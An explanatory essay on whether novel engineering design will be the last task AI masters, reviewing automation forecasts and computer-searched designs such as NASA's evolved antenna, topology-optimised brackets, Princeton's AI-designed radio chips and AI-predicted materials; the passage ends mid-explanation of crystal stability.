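# Is novel engineering design the last task AI will master?

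## The expected order of automation and what counts as novel design

Engineering design turns a need into something a workshop or factory can make. Most of it adapts existing products, such as by enlarging a pump or laying out an aircraft cabin for another airline. A smaller part is novel engineering design, which means devising an artefact that meets a need through a form, mechanism or principle not already used for that need.

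Forecasters of automation have usually expected that smaller part to be among the last work automated. They expected routine tasks to come first, meaning work that follows steps someone can write down in advance, such as copying invoices into a ledger. This expectation is older than today's artificial intelligence (AI), and there were good reasons for it. Whether it still holds depends on what AI systems can do and on what one means by "novel" and "last", so two people can agree on every fact about AI and still disagree about the order.

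### Where the expectation came from

Around 2000, economists knew that industries that bought computers also employed more college graduates, but they disagreed about why. *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003) explained the link by sorting tasks instead of workers. It defines a task as routine if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules. Monitoring the temperature of a steel finishing line and moving a windscreen into place on an assembly line are both routine. A task is non-routine if nobody understands its rules well enough to program them.

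The distinction between routine and non-routine tasks does not depend on how difficult they are for people. The economists classed driving through city traffic and reading a scrawled cheque as non-routine, though most adults do both without much thought. They explained this with the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that "We can know more than we can tell." They also classed creative work and general problem-solving as non-routine, and wrote that such tasks "do not (yet) lend themselves to computerization".

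Their model of the economy fits on one line:

Q = (L_R + C)^(1−β) · L_N^β, with β between 0 and 1

Q is output, L_R is routine labour, L_N is non-routine labour and C is computer capital. The model adds routine labour and computers together, so one can replace the other unit for unit. Employers will therefore pay no more for routine work than for the computing that can do it, and the price of that computing keeps falling. An extra unit of non-routine labour adds β · ((L_R + C) / L_N)^(1−β) to output, and this amount grows as C grows. So cheap computers compete with clerks and make engineers more productive. American data on job requirements from 1960 to 1998 fitted the model. From the 1970s, routine work shrank as a share of what people did, mostly in the industries that computerised fastest. The model could account for an estimated 60 per cent of the shift in demand towards college graduates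 between 1970 and 1998.

The argument rested on how people programmed computers at the time. Autor and colleagues called the need for explicit instructions a binding constraint "at present", and they mentioned neural networks, which learn patterns from examples, in a footnote on technologies under development. So the 2003 theory gives a strong reason to expect rule-following software to reach creative work late, but a much weaker reason to expect the same of software that learns without explicit rules.

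Ten years later that gap had become hard to ignore. Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, kept the equation but changed which labour went inside the bracket. They argued that, given enough data, computers could take over almost any task, routine or not, unless it involved one of three bottlenecks: perception and manipulation, social intelligence, or creative intelligence.

In "The Future of Employment" (2013), Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne worked with a group of machine-learning researchers to label 70 occupations by hand. An occupation got a 1 if the group thought computer-controlled equipment could do all of its tasks, and a 0 otherwise. Frey and Osborne then took nine scores for each occupation from O*NET, the US Labor Department's database of jobs, using two of them, "originality" and "fine arts", to represent creative intelligence. They trained a classifier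 on the scores and labels and used it to estimate the probability of computerisation for 702 occupations. Mechanical engineers got 0.011, and mechanical drafters, who produce the drawings that engineers need, got 0.68. Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks got 0.98, and data entry keyers got 0.99.

Frey and Osborne suggested reading the scale as a rough timeline with two waves. Transport, office and production work would be automated first. Progress would then slow, and the second wave would begin only once someone solved creative and social intelligence. This is the best-known version of the expected order. About 47 per cent of American employment fell in the high-risk group.

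The 0.011 estimate for mechanical engineers is less reliable than its three decimal places suggest. The classifier scored nearly 0.9 on occupations held back from training, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, but that score measured how well it reproduced labels the researchers had assigned by hand. They had labeled civil and electrical engineers 0 (not automatable) and data entry keyers 1 (automatable), so the ranking of clerks before engineers was partly an input. A job also counted as automatable only if every one of its tasks was, so a low figure for mechanical engineers is compatible with a computer that is brilliant at inventing mechanisms but cannot talk to a supplier.

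Frey and Osborne argue that creative work is hard to automate because a program needs a clear statement of what makes a new thing good. Producing novelty, in their view, "is not particularly difficult", but a computer that made jokes would need some method of measuring how subtle a joke is. This argument fits engineering less well, because customers can often specify what they want. A buyer of pumps can state the price, along with the flow, pressure and power draw, which a test rig can check. That removes part of the obstacle. Frey and Osborne came close to this point in a passage on software, where they expected algorithms to reach "holistic solutions that might never occur to a human". They nonetheless kept engineers among the safest occupations, while allowing that computers might fully replace them in the long run.

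Later forecasters changed the method more than the ranking of creative work. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed this literature and found that most methods rate how susceptible work is to automation in principle, without predicting when it will be automated, and that many do not separate doing a whole task from speeding it up. When other economists scored tasks instead of whole occupations, the high-risk share dropped to 9 per cent across the rich countries of the OECD. The review also covers a 2022 survey of 738 machine-learning authors. Their median guess was about 10 years until AI could do everything a truck driver or a shop assistant does, and about 80 years until it could do every occupation. Candidates for the last occupation included philosophers and AI researchers, because their work requires originality, and nurses, therapists, politicians and chief executives,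 because theirs requires care or charisma. So specialists in 2022 still expected creative work to be among the last automated, but not alone in last place.

The number of people in an occupation cannot show which of its tasks machines have mastered. *Expertise*, a 2025 paper by Autor and Thompson that revises the 2003 framework, compares two clerical occupations in the United States, both full of routine tasks that computers took over. Between 1980 and 2018, the number of bookkeepers and accounting clerks fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million while their real hourly pay rose. The number of stock and inventory clerks rose from 0.54 million to 1.48 million while their pay fell. The paper's explanation is that automation removed the easy part of the bookkeepers' work and the skilled part of the inventory clerks' work. Because an occupation can lose its routine tasks and still grow, the same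 caution applies to changes in employment since 2013.

### Altman's change of view

Outside economics, the best-known person to have changed his mind is Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI. In 2014, when he ran the start-up fund Y Combinator, he told a *Wall Street Journal* conference that computers and people are good at very different things. He said a computer doctor would beat a human one on numbers, but the world was "nowhere near any computer system that is any good at" judgement, creativity or empathy.

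OpenAI released an image generator in April 2022. In *DALL•E 2*, Altman described the conventional wisdom of a decade earlier, that AI would first affect physical labour, then cognitive labour, and perhaps some day creative labour. He wrote that it now looked as if the order would be reversed. At a conference in October 2023, Altman said that "creativity has been easier for AI than people thought". Jones (2023), in *How Sam Altman got it wrong on a key part of AI*, counted Altman among the people who had been wrong. Altman's 2014 remarks support that reading, although he does not admit to being wrong in the quoted sentence.

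Altman's reversal was based on pictures, poems and song lyrics. A picture succeeds if somebody likes it, but a gearbox also has to carry its load for years without cracking a tooth, and be made at an acceptable price. The reversal is therefore strong evidence against the general claim that creative work comes last, but only weak evidence against the claim about machines. Still, a forecaster can no longer argue that engineers are safe simply because their work involves making new things.

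### P-1 AI's roadmap

Some people who build AI for engineers still plan in something like the old order. P-1 AI is an American start-up whose founders include Paul Eremenko, a former chief technology officer of Airbus, and Aleksa Gordić, a former Google DeepMind researcher. When it announced itself in April 2025, the company planned for its AI agent, Archie, to start at the level of a junior engineer on "the dull and repetitive tasks" and eventually help people build things they do not know how to build today, such as starships and Dyson spheres (hypothetical structures that would enclose a star to collect its energy).

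Eremenko spelled out the path in a 2025 interview, Sequoia Capital's *From Data Centers to Dyson Spheres*. It has two scales. One is the complexity of the product: a cooling system for a data centre has about 1,000 unique parts and an airliner about a million, and the company hoped to climb one factor of ten a year. The other is a ladder of skills adapted from a 1950s classification of human learning:

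1. recalling facts about a design
2. understanding what each part does
3. evaluating a design, or a change to it
4. finding mistakes and filling gaps
5. producing a new design, or a significant change to an existing one
6. reflecting on the process just used, and on where it could have gone wrong

Novel design is fifth of six in the expected order of automation. The last is a kind of self-criticism that, according to Eremenko, most working engineers do not do very well either.

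Eremenko gave mostly practical reasons for this order. A model that predicts what happens when the wing of an Airbus A320 grows by 10 per cent would ideally learn from millions of aircraft designs, but aviation has produced perhaps a thousand. So the company generates artificial designs, simulates them and trains on the results, which is easier for cooling systems because their physics is simpler. The order also reflects where customers spend their money. Airbus seldom designs an aircraft from scratch, and most engineers at most industrial companies spend their time on variants for particular buyers, so that is where the budget is. The roadmap is therefore better evidence of where the company expects to earn money first than of which tasks are hard for AI.

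The founders differed somewhat on how hard it would be to climb the ladder. Gordić said in the launch announcement that it needed "really fundamental breakthroughs both in data and models", while Eremenko told the interviewers that it needed no research breakthroughs. By January 2026, a commentary in Fortune (2026) had reported a pilot with Daikin, the Japanese air conditioner maker, in which the system's role resembled that of a junior engineer working on a specific range of products. Simplify's *P1 AI*, a company profile on a jobs site, lists a further $50 million of funding, reported in July 2026. The pilot and the funding are consistent with work on the lowest rungs but are not evidence about rung five.

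### The stages of design, and which of them are routine

"Engineering design" covers work of very different kinds, and an electric kettle is enough to separate them. Its maker goes through roughly eight stages.

| Stage | For the kettle | Routine? |
|---|---|---|
| Need | Somebody notices that people want boiling water fast, without a stove | No |
| Specification | 1.5 litres in under four minutes; switches itself off; handle stays cool | Partly. Copying limits from a safety standard is; deciding what to promise the buyer is not |
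| Concept | A heating element under a steel plate, a switch that steam trips, a cordless base | Only if the maker picks a form it already sells |
| Detailed design | Wall thickness, screws, seals, drawings | Mostly |
| Analysis | Heating time, temperature of the outer wall, stress in the handle | Mostly, once an engineer has decided which effects matter |
| Manufacture | Moulding, pressing, assembly | Yes for the ten-thousandth kettle, no for a new production process |
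| Testing | Boil it thousands of times, drop it, run it dry | Yes, until a result surprises somebody |
| Certification | Compare the results with the safety standard and sign | The comparison is; taking responsibility is not |

The stages of design depend on each other, as the kettle's power requirement shows. Heating 1.5 kilograms of water from 20 to 100 degrees takes 1.5 × 4.19 × 80, or about 500 kilojoules. To do that in four minutes, or 240 seconds, the element must deliver at least 2.1 kilowatts. A British socket can supply about 3 kilowatts, but an ordinary American one, at 120 volts and 15 amperes, can supply only 1.8. Changing the kettle's shape can't solve this, so an American designer must go back and revise the specification to allow less water or more time.

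A calculator can do the multiplication, but the engineer knows that the socket, not the colour of the lid, is the deciding factor. In Sequoia Capital's interview, Eremenko similarly described the core of the job as distilling the few requirements that drive the design, proposing solutions, sizing them roughly while choosing which physics to include, and then picking the right tools for detailed analysis.

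The marks in the table are open to dispute, especially for concepts. *What if AI could design a jet engine* (Goldman, 2025) lists the repetitive tasks that P-1 AI meant to hand to Archie, including interpreting requirements, generating early design concepts and checking compliance with regulations. Most people would consider only the compliance check clerical. But generating concepts can also be repetitive, depending on the product. A firm designing its hundredth variant of a cooling unit chooses the concept from a family of designs it knows well, and an experienced engineer could write down most of the rules for choosing. The first firm to make such a unit had no existing family to choose from. Both firms would call this stage concept design, so a report that "AI now does concept design" means little unless the reader knows whether the concept came from an existing family.

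### Three kinds of novelty

In *The Creative Mind*, the British cognitive scientist Margaret Boden defines creativity as the ability to come up with ideas or artefacts that are new and valuable, a definition that Frey and Osborne borrowed. She also separates what is new to the person who thinks of it from what is new in history. Novel engineering design has to meet something close to the historical test, so reinventing a mechanism that other makers already use for the same purpose does not count.

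Boden distinguished three ways of arriving at something new.

Combination joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. For example, a kettle with the double wall of a vacuum flask keeps water hot for hours. Both parts already existed, but the first person to join them for this purpose still made something new. Most combinations are useless, so the skill lies in finding the ones that make sense.

Exploration means finding an untried possibility within a known space. Eremenko's question about the A320 involves a small step of this kind, since a wing with 10 per cent more area is still the same sort of wing. A longer search through thousands of combinations of sweep, thickness and taper may produce a wing that no engineer would have drawn, but those few numbers can still describe every candidate.

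Transformation changes the space of possible designs. Designers of piston aero engines in the 1930s chose the number of cylinders, their bore and stroke, and the size of the propeller. No choice of those values produces a turbojet, in which air flows continuously through a compressor, a combustion chamber and a turbine and leaves as a jet that pushes the aircraft. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany had to drop the assumption that pistons produce the power, and engineers then needed different variables to describe the engine.

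The line between exploration and transformation is blurry because it depends on how someone defines the search space. A search over the tube diameters of a bicycle frame can never produce a frame without tubes, but a search over every possible arrangement of metal in the same volume can, and in that search the tubeless frame counts as exploration. Calling a result "mere exploration" may therefore describe how broadly a programmer defined the search more than how new the result is. The fifth rung of P-1 AI's ladder blurs the line further because it includes both brand-new designs and significant changes to old ones, so a system could reach it by exploration alone.

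### Three meanings of "last"

The claim that novel design is the last task AI will master compares design with all other tasks, so testing it requires evidence about routine work as well as design. "Master" can also be defined by at least three standards, and the claim can be true by one and false by another.

"Last" can mean the last task that AI is shown to do even once, so a single success is enough for a task to count. One well-documented case refutes the assumption in this sense if an AI system proposed a form, mechanism or principle that nobody had used for that need, someone built it and it worked, and AI had still not managed some routine task even once at that date. The assumption would be supported if AI had demonstrated every task on a long list of routine ones, while its supposed inventions failed on inspection because an old paper already contained the idea, the device worked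 only in simulation, or a human engineer supplied the decisive step. Altman's change of mind concerns this sense of "last". This standard is the easiest to meet, and also the easiest to meet by luck, since inventors publish their successes and seldom their failures.

"Last" could mean the last task AI does reliably. Testing this requires a set of design problems fixed in advance, tests that the system could not use while developing its designs, and a count of how many designs passed and failed. Routine work should be tested the same way, with a competent person's error rate as the benchmark. The assumption that novel design comes last is supported if AI gets nearly every ledger right but only an occasional new mechanism, and weakened if the two success rates are close or reversed. In a 2025 interview with Sequoia Capital, Eremenko conceded that, beyond a "vibe test", there was no good answer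 to how capable Archie was. His company planned to give the same exam to Archie and to entry-level, average and expert engineers.

The comparison is complicated because a program that fails more often per attempt can still deliver work with fewer errors, and customers care about the delivered work. A program that proposes a thousand antennas, of which 999 fail, succeeds if a quick simulation picks out the good one. A program that makes one wrong entry in every thousand may be a nuisance to an accountant who has no easy way to find the error.

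Novel design could be last in the sense of being the last task done without people. The evidence here is which steps people still did, such as noticing the need, writing the specification, building the simulation that scored the designs, throwing out the absurd ones, or signing the certificate. Frey and Osborne's labels belong here because Frey and Osborne asked whether computers could do the whole job. So does the far end of P-1 AI's plan, where someone tells a system to start building a Dyson sphere and it does. The assumption that novel design comes last is supported if people disappear from routine work while they remain indispensable to invention, and weakened if they stay just as long in routine work. That disappearance can't be taken for granted, since Autor and Thompson counted 1.11 million bookkeepers and accounting clerks in 2018, after decades of accounting software.

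People may also stay involved for reasons unrelated to what AI can do. A regulator can require a named engineer's signature on an aircraft part. A society may insist on meaningful human control, which requires that a system respond to human reasons and that its results trace back to a person who understands and answers for them. If engineers still sign for aircraft in 2040, that alone will not show whether AI could have designed the aircraft without them.

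## Antennas, load-bearing parts and radio chips shaped by computer search

In 2006 three NASA satellites carried antennas whose shape a computer program, rather than an engineer, had come up with. This was well over a decade before language models, the text-trained programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, became useful to engineers.

These programs run a search loop, which proposes designs, scores them and bases the next proposals on the best ones. The evaluator, which does the scoring, can be a simulation or a test on real hardware. People decide what the loop may vary and what the evaluator measures, and those decisions account for much of the difference between a dull result and a surprising one.

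### The antenna on Space Technology 5

Space Technology 5 was a mission of three small satellites that exchanged data with the ground in the X band, radio frequencies from about 8 to 12 gigahertz. By hand, the mission's antenna contractor designed a quadrifilar helix, in which four wires wind round a common axis like the threads of a screw. Lohn, Linden and colleagues (2003), in *Evolutionary Design of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission*, presented a competing antenna designed by a genetic algorithm, which searches by repeating four steps modelled on breeding.

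1. Encode. The program stores each antenna as data it can alter. The NASA team ran two algorithms with different encodings. One stored an antenna as a list of numbers and could draw only unbranched arms of wire. The other stored a tree of building instructions, so an arm could fork.
2. Mutate. The program copies existing antennas and makes random changes to the copies, such as moving a bend a few millimetres.
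3. Simulate. Software that solves the equations of electromagnetism predicts how strongly each new antenna would radiate in each direction. A formula called the fitness function turns the prediction into a score.
4. Select. The program drops the low scorers, keeps the high scorers as parents and goes back to step 2.

None of these steps uses a theory of what makes a good antenna. Trying every shape would be impossible. An arm with five joints has three coordinates per joint, or 15 numbers in total, and allowing 100 values for each number gives 10^30 possible arms. Selection makes the search practical because each round starts from shapes that already partly work.

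The team built the best antenna from each algorithm and measured both against the contractor's helix. Hornby, Lohn and Linden wrote that both "outperformed" it, but in another account, members of the same team called the two antennas comparable to the helix. The modest wording is safer to rely on, and it still means that a program with a simulator and a way of drawing wires matched a specialist firm's design.

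Both verdicts describe the first pair of antennas, which never flew. While they were in flight-qualification testing, NASA changed the satellites' orbit, which changed the antenna's requirements. Lohn, Hornby and Linden report in *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas* that the team made minimal changes to its algorithms, chiefly to the fitness function, and ran them again. The team built and tested two new antennas, and NASA approved one of them. Three copies flew from 22 March to 30 June 2006, the first computer-evolved hardware in space. Search therefore has a practical advantage that a comparison of signal strength doesn't show. The team could reuse its program to produce a new shape, whereas much of a hand designer's work goes into one particular shape.

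In Boden's terms this is exploration, because both encodings could produce only bent wires, a type of antenna as old as any. But the form was new and met a real need, so it counts as novel engineering design in form, though not in mechanism or principle.

### Thompson's circuit

Ten years before that launch, Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex evolved circuits without a simulator. He used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip of simple logic cells whose functions and wiring a user sets by loading a string of bits. He bred these strings with a genetic algorithm and scored each one by loading it into a real chip and measuring what the chip did (Thompson, 1996, *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*).

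The circuit had to tell a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz tone by putting out a 1 for one and a 0 for the other. A digital designer would normally count clock ticks between the peaks of the incoming wave, but Thompson gave the chip no clock. Its cells switch in billionths of a second, while a single cycle of the faster tone lasts a ten-thousandth of a second, so the circuit had to respond to intervals tens of thousands of times longer than the delay of any of its parts. According to the column *Whatever happened to evolvable hardware?*, the string had 1,800 bits, which allows about 10^542 settings, and the algorithm needed some 3,500 rounds to find one that worked.

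The result made little sense as a digital circuit. It occupied a ten-by-ten block of cells, and Thompson could freeze many of them at a constant value without harming performance. But freezing certain others made the circuit perform worse, even though they had no wired path to the working part. Elektor's *Circuit Shorts* (2021) also notes that parts that looked unnecessary were essential. Those cells must have influenced the rest by some route other than the chip's wiring, such as the shared power supply. Thompson had not designed any such effect, but the evaluator rewarded whatever separated the tones on that chip, including unintended physical effects.

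That also shows the method's weakness. Two chips of the same model differ slightly, and a circuit that exploits the quirks of one may not work on the next, or on the same chip on a hot day. Engineers call this overfitting, meaning that a design does well on the tests used in development and worse on others. A simulator would have prevented it, but would also have left out the effects that made the circuit work.

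Of the cases here, Thompson's has the best claim to transformation. Digital designers assume that every signal is a 0 or a 1 and that parts affect each other only through wires, and nobody can explain this circuit under those assumptions. Thompson wrote that evolution could explore "beyond the scope of conventional design methods". But the program searched the same 1,800 bits from start to finish, so the result broke people's assumptions about circuits without changing the space the program searched. It was also a single working circuit and did not give engineers a new set of variables to design with, as the turbojet did.

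### Load-bearing parts

An engineer designing a bracket by hand usually starts from a familiar shape, such as an L-shaped plate, and adjusts its thickness. Topology optimisation, which dates from the late 1980s, instead starts from a block of space divided into thousands or millions of small cells. The engineer specifies where the part bolts on, where the load acts and how much material it may use. The program then calculates a density ρ for each cell, from 0 (empty) to 1 (solid).

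The program then minimises compliance, which is the force on the part multiplied by the distance the loaded point moves. A bracket that gives way by 2 millimetres under 1,000 newtons has a compliance of 2 joules, and one that gives way by 1 millimetre has half that. In symbols:

minimise c = F · u, subject to K(ρ) u = F and Σ ρ_i v_i ≤ V

F stands for the loads, u for the displacements they cause, K for the stiffness of the whole part, v_i for the volume of cell i, and V for the volume limit.

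One difficulty remains. A workshop cannot mill steel that is half there, so the program has to end up with cells that are nearly empty or nearly solid. Forcing each cell to be 0 or 1 from the start would turn the problem into a hopeless count of combinations. The usual answer is to let densities vary smoothly but make the in-between values a bad bargain, by setting the stiffness E of a cell as

E = ρ^p · E0

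where E0 is the stiffness of the solid material and p is a penalty that the engineer chooses, commonly 3. A half-dense cell then has 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125 of the full stiffness. It costs 50 per cent of the weight and delivers 12.5 per cent of the stiffness.

If two cells side by side share a load and there is only enough material to fill one of them, spreading it evenly gives the pair 0.125 + 0.125 = 0.25 of a solid cell's stiffness. Putting it all in one cell gives a stiffness of 1, four times as much for the same weight. With p = 1, both arrangements would have a stiffness of 1, and the program would rate them equally.

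The search starts with the same density everywhere. One simulation of the loaded part shows how much each cell deforms, and from this the program calculates how much the compliance would fall if that cell had slightly more material. For p = 3 and equal deformation, the benefit is proportional to 3ρ², which is 3 for a solid cell, 0.75 for a half-dense one and 0.12 for a cell at one-fifth density. The program moves material from cells where it reduces compliance little to cells where it reduces it more, then simulates again. As it repeats this, struts and holes form. Because one simulation gives the benefit for every cell, the method can handle a million cells, too many for a genetic algorithm that tries random changes.

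Because of the same arithmetic, cells that get ahead early tend to stay ahead, so the final shape may be better than its near neighbours without being the best possible. The program also optimises only for the requirements it is given. If the engineer leaves out vibration, fatigue or the reach of a milling cutter, the stiffest bracket may crack or be impossible to make.

Commercial generative design software makes this method, or similar ones, available to ordinary engineers. The user enters the attachment points, the space the part must avoid, the loads, the candidate materials and the manufacturing process, and the software returns a set of shapes to choose from. Ryan McClelland, an engineer at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, used such software to design brackets and mounts for scientific instruments, and called the results "evolved structures". They look like bone, and a vendor can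 mill them from a solid block of metal.

This is exploration again, and some of what it finds was already known. In 1904 the Australian engineer Anthony Michell worked out which layouts of thin bars carry a load with the least material, and topology optimisation reproduces those layouts on simple problems. A bone-like bracket is usually a new shape for its particular job, but it applies the old idea of putting metal along the paths the load takes.

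### The Princeton radio chips

Radio-frequency chips send and receive the signals in phones, car radars and satellite links. Computers have long laid out ordinary processors, but a radio chip still takes an expert months, because at these frequencies the shape of the metal affects how the circuit behaves. A 60-gigahertz wave is 5 millimetres long in air and roughly half that on a chip, so a strip a few tenths of a millimetre long delays and reflects the signal.

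Yang's Princeton thesis, *AI-Enabled Design of mm-Wave & Sub-THz Frequency Chips* (2025), describes the conventional way to design these chips. The designer starts from target performance, chooses a general architecture, picks a known circuit for each stage of amplification and adjusts its values until the active part works. The passive parts, metal shapes that carry and transform the signal without amplifying it, are also chosen from a stock of known coils and lines.

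Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton started with the passive parts. In *Deep-Learning-Based Inverse-Designed Millimeter-Wave Passives and Power Amplifiers*, Karahan, Liu and Sengupta (2023) argued that there is no reason to think the standard shapes are anywhere near the best a factory could make. They used inverse design, which starts from the desired performance and computes a structure that delivers it. The idea came from photonics, where researchers had used it to design devices that steer light.

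They search through patterns on a flat grid of tiles, each either metal or blank. An 18-by-18 grid, a size the group still uses, has 324 tiles and so about 10^97 possible patterns. For each pattern, the designer needs the scattering parameters, which give how much of a wave entering at one connection reflects and how much comes out at the others, at every frequency. A full electromagnetic simulation computes them accurately but too slowly for a search that must try huge numbers of patterns.

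The group therefore trained a neural network as a surrogate model, a fast approximation of the slow simulation. It predicts the scattering parameters of any pattern, in milliseconds according to AInauten, a newsletter that summarised Sengupta's later account. A search algorithm, often a genetic one, can then rearrange tiles until the predicted behaviour meets the specification, and the slow simulator checks the best candidates.

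As a test, Karahan and colleagues designed the output network of a power amplifier, the part that matches the transistors to the antenna. The amplifier, built in a silicon-germanium process, delivered 16.7 to 19.5 dBm (about 47 to 89 milliwatts) from 30 to 94 gigahertz and converted 16 to 24.7 per cent of its supply power into added signal power. Its bandwidth is the most notable result, since the top frequency is more than three times the bottom one. They describe the network as "seemingly arbitrary-looking".

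The group then moved on to the transistors. Zhou, Karahan and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Enabled Design Space Discovery and End-to-end Synthesis for RFICs*, added reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from a score. That program chooses the architecture, circuit and component values, and inverse design generates the metal structures. The paper demonstrates power amplifiers between 30 and 120 gigahertz.

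Sengupta described the work in *IEEE Spectrum* in June 2026. Toohey (2026), in *AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes and beat human ones*, quotes Sengupta comparing one amplifier to "an arbitrary pattern or perhaps a QR code". By then the group also had a diffusion model, the type of program behind many image generators, that produced a structure ready for manufacture in about six minutes. Toohey likens the training to that of AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing itself, but the parallel is loose because an amplifier has no opponent and the score comes from simulated physics.

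Toohey also relays the claim that the prototypes beat the best silicon circuits on bandwidth, power and efficiency. That claim comes from the group that designed them, and which circuits are "best" depends on the frequencies and figures compared. The approach has also worked for other groups. Engineers at the University of Southern California use several of a chip's metal layers where the Princeton work used one, and USC Viterbi's *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* (2026) credits the extra layers for chips that are smaller and perform better. Smaller chips save money because chip area costs $5,000 to $200,000 per square millimetre. In photonics, Live Science's *'Beyond human intuition'* (2026) reports three components for light-based chips that an algorithm shrank by up to 500 times.

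The Princeton search covered a much wider range of designs than the antenna search, because its grid can form the textbook shapes and vast numbers of others. It was still exploration, since people made the transforming step when they stopped choosing among coils and lines and treated the metal as a grid of free tiles.

### Layouts that engineers cannot read

Zhou and Sengupta (2026), of the Princeton group, write in *Can Language Models See the Circuit in Pixelated RFIC Passives?* that designers find the structures unintuitive and that how they work "has received little study". If the search misses its target, or a chip comes back from the factory with its performance shifted, there is no established method for finding out why.

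Engineers can also ask the software for more conventional designs. In 2026, Zhou, Karahan and colleagues presented a design program for low-noise amplifiers that lets the user set the style anywhere from "classical" to "non-intuitive". Electronics For You, a trade magazine, describes the setting as a balance between performance and interpretability, with the most unconventional layouts at the end that most favors performance. If that trade-off holds in general, engineers who insist on layouts they can understand will give up some performance.

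Zhou and Sengupta tried another approach and had a language model explain the layouts. They gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 22 layouts as rows of characters, with one symbol for metal and another for blank, and switched off all its tools, including any calculator. For each layout, the model had to describe an equivalent circuit, meaning a conventional circuit that would behave the same way, and predict the layout's response. Eight of the layouts came from a genetic algorithm, five were random patterns, one was a straight line, and eight were hand-drawn loops.

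The model read the connections correctly in all 22, but its numerical predictions were less accurate. On a scale where 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible, its average error in predicted impedance (the opposition a circuit presents to an alternating signal) was 0.30 on the genetic designs, against 0.76 for guessing 50 ohms every time. It placed features about 16 per cent too low in frequency, and it named the intended operating frequency to within 15 per cent for only three of the eight designs.

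The repair test is more informative. The model could change at most twelve tiles in each of seven genetic designs that had failed their specification, with five simulations to check its attempts. All seven improved and five met the specification. In one, the model identified a patch of metal connected only to ground. It changed two tiles to disconnect the patch from ground and join it to the signal path, where it would act as a capacitor. The original network delivered 83 per cent of the available power. The model predicted 91 per cent for its repair, and the simulation showed 90. A repair run cost about $3.60.

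Zhou and Sengupta ran each repair once and checked the results only in simulation. They did not test whether random changes, with the same five simulations and twelve tiles, would have done as well. The two-tile repair is hard to attribute to luck, since the model output a reason and a close prediction beforehand, but the overall result of five out of seven could partly reflect how easy the designs were to fix.

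The strange layouts seem to achieve familiar effects with unfamiliar shapes, which would make them new in form but not in principle. The language model described one genetic design as a ladder of inductances and capacitances that steps the impedance down, followed by an inductance to ground, a circuit any radio engineer would recognise. Zhou and Sengupta also cite measurements of another tiled filter in which the currents resembled those in coupled lines and stubs, both standard components. These measurements are stronger evidence than the model's description, because a model trained on textbooks may describe unfamiliar layouts as textbook circuits.

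### What people still did

| Case | People decided beforehand | The program worked out | People did afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space Technology 5 antenna | Requirements, two encodings, fitness function, simulator | Shape of the wire | Built and tested prototypes; revised the fitness function for a new orbit; approved the flight design |
| Thompson's circuit | Task, chip, block of cells, scoring method | All 1,800 bits | Tried to explain why it worked |
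| Topology-optimised bracket | Attachment points, loads, material limit, penalty | Where the material goes | Choose among shapes, check what the program ignored, make the part |
| Princeton amplifier of 2023 | Frequency band, tile grid, training of the surrogate model | Pattern of the output network | Built and measured the chip |

In every row, people noticed the need, wrote the specification and supplied the evaluator. The share of the work left to people has shrunk fastest in radio chips, where the Princeton group's programs went from designing one metal network in 2023 to designing the architecture, circuit and layout in 2025. Princeton University's *Princeton will lead U.S. effort to design better chips for wireless communication* (2025) describes a joint government and industry project, worth about $10 million and led by Sengupta, to automate more of the work.

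Language models have begun to take over steps that people did around the search loop. In *TACS-RF*, Nagulu (2026) used an agent, a language model that carries out a task in many steps using tools, to design a transmitter for 240 to 251 gigahertz. The agent, based on Claude Opus 4.8, operated the industry's standard design software. It designed the oscillator, power drivers, frequency doubler, antenna and the networks between them "semi-autonomously", and the performance figures come from simulation. It did more of the engineer's job than the Princeton search did, but with more conventional parts, all of which radio engineers already have names for. A system can therefore be far ahead in autonomy and behind in novelty, or the reverse.

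The forecasts were about computers in general, so these older programs count against them even if they aren't AI in the sense people now mean. Topology optimisation, which is calculus run many times, isn't. Autor, Levy and Murnane argued in a 2003 paper that creative work was hard to automate because people couldn't write down rules for it. The NASA team never wrote rules for inventing an antenna. They wrote rules for varying a wire and scoring the result, which are far easier to put into words, and the antenna was in orbit three years after the paper appeared.

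## New materials predicted by AI and made in the laboratory

The antenna, the brackets and the radio chips were new shapes made from existing materials. Other programs search for new materials, which can matter more because a whole industry may depend on one compound, as rechargeable batteries long did on lithium cobalt oxide. Before anyone uses a new material, somebody has to propose a crystal, make it, characterise it (work out what came out of the furnace) and qualify it (show that it does some job well, affordably and for long enough).

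Qualifying a crystal, which means testing whether it meets the requirements of a particular use, is the only step that ties it to a need. A crystal without a use is not yet novel engineering design. Most of the large numbers in this field count crystals that programs have only proposed.

### How a program judges a crystal that nobody has made

A program can estimate whether a crystal would last or break down into other substances before anyone tries to make it. The estimate starts from the formation energy, which is the energy of the compound minus that of its pure elements, divided by the number of atoms. A negative value means that the compound has less energy than the separate elements. Researchers calculate the formation energy in electronvolts (eV) per atom, using density functional theory (DFT), an approximate way of solving the quantum mechanics of a crystal's electrons.

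A compound with a negative formation energy can still be unstable, because its atoms may have a lower energy when they form other compounds of the same elements. Suppose, in invented numbers, that elements A and B form a known compound AB with a formation energy of −1.00 eV per atom, and a program proposes A₃B at −0.40. The four atoms in A₃B could instead form one unit of AB and two atoms of pure A, with a total energy of 2 × (−1.00) + 2 × 0 = −2.00 eV, or −0.50 per atom. Decomposing would therefore lower the energy of the proposed crystal by 0.10 eV per atom.

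On a graph of energy against composition, the best available mixtures form a line like a string pulled tight beneath all the points. This line is the convex hull, and a crystal's distance from it is its energy above the hull, here 0.10 eV per atom. If the calculation had given −0.53 instead, A₃B would lie below the old line and become part of a new one. But a crystal is stable only relative to the competitors in the database, so a later discovery could put A₃B above the hull again. If someone found A₂B at −0.75, for example, three atoms of A₂B and one of A would average −0.56, and A₃B would be 0.03 above the hull.

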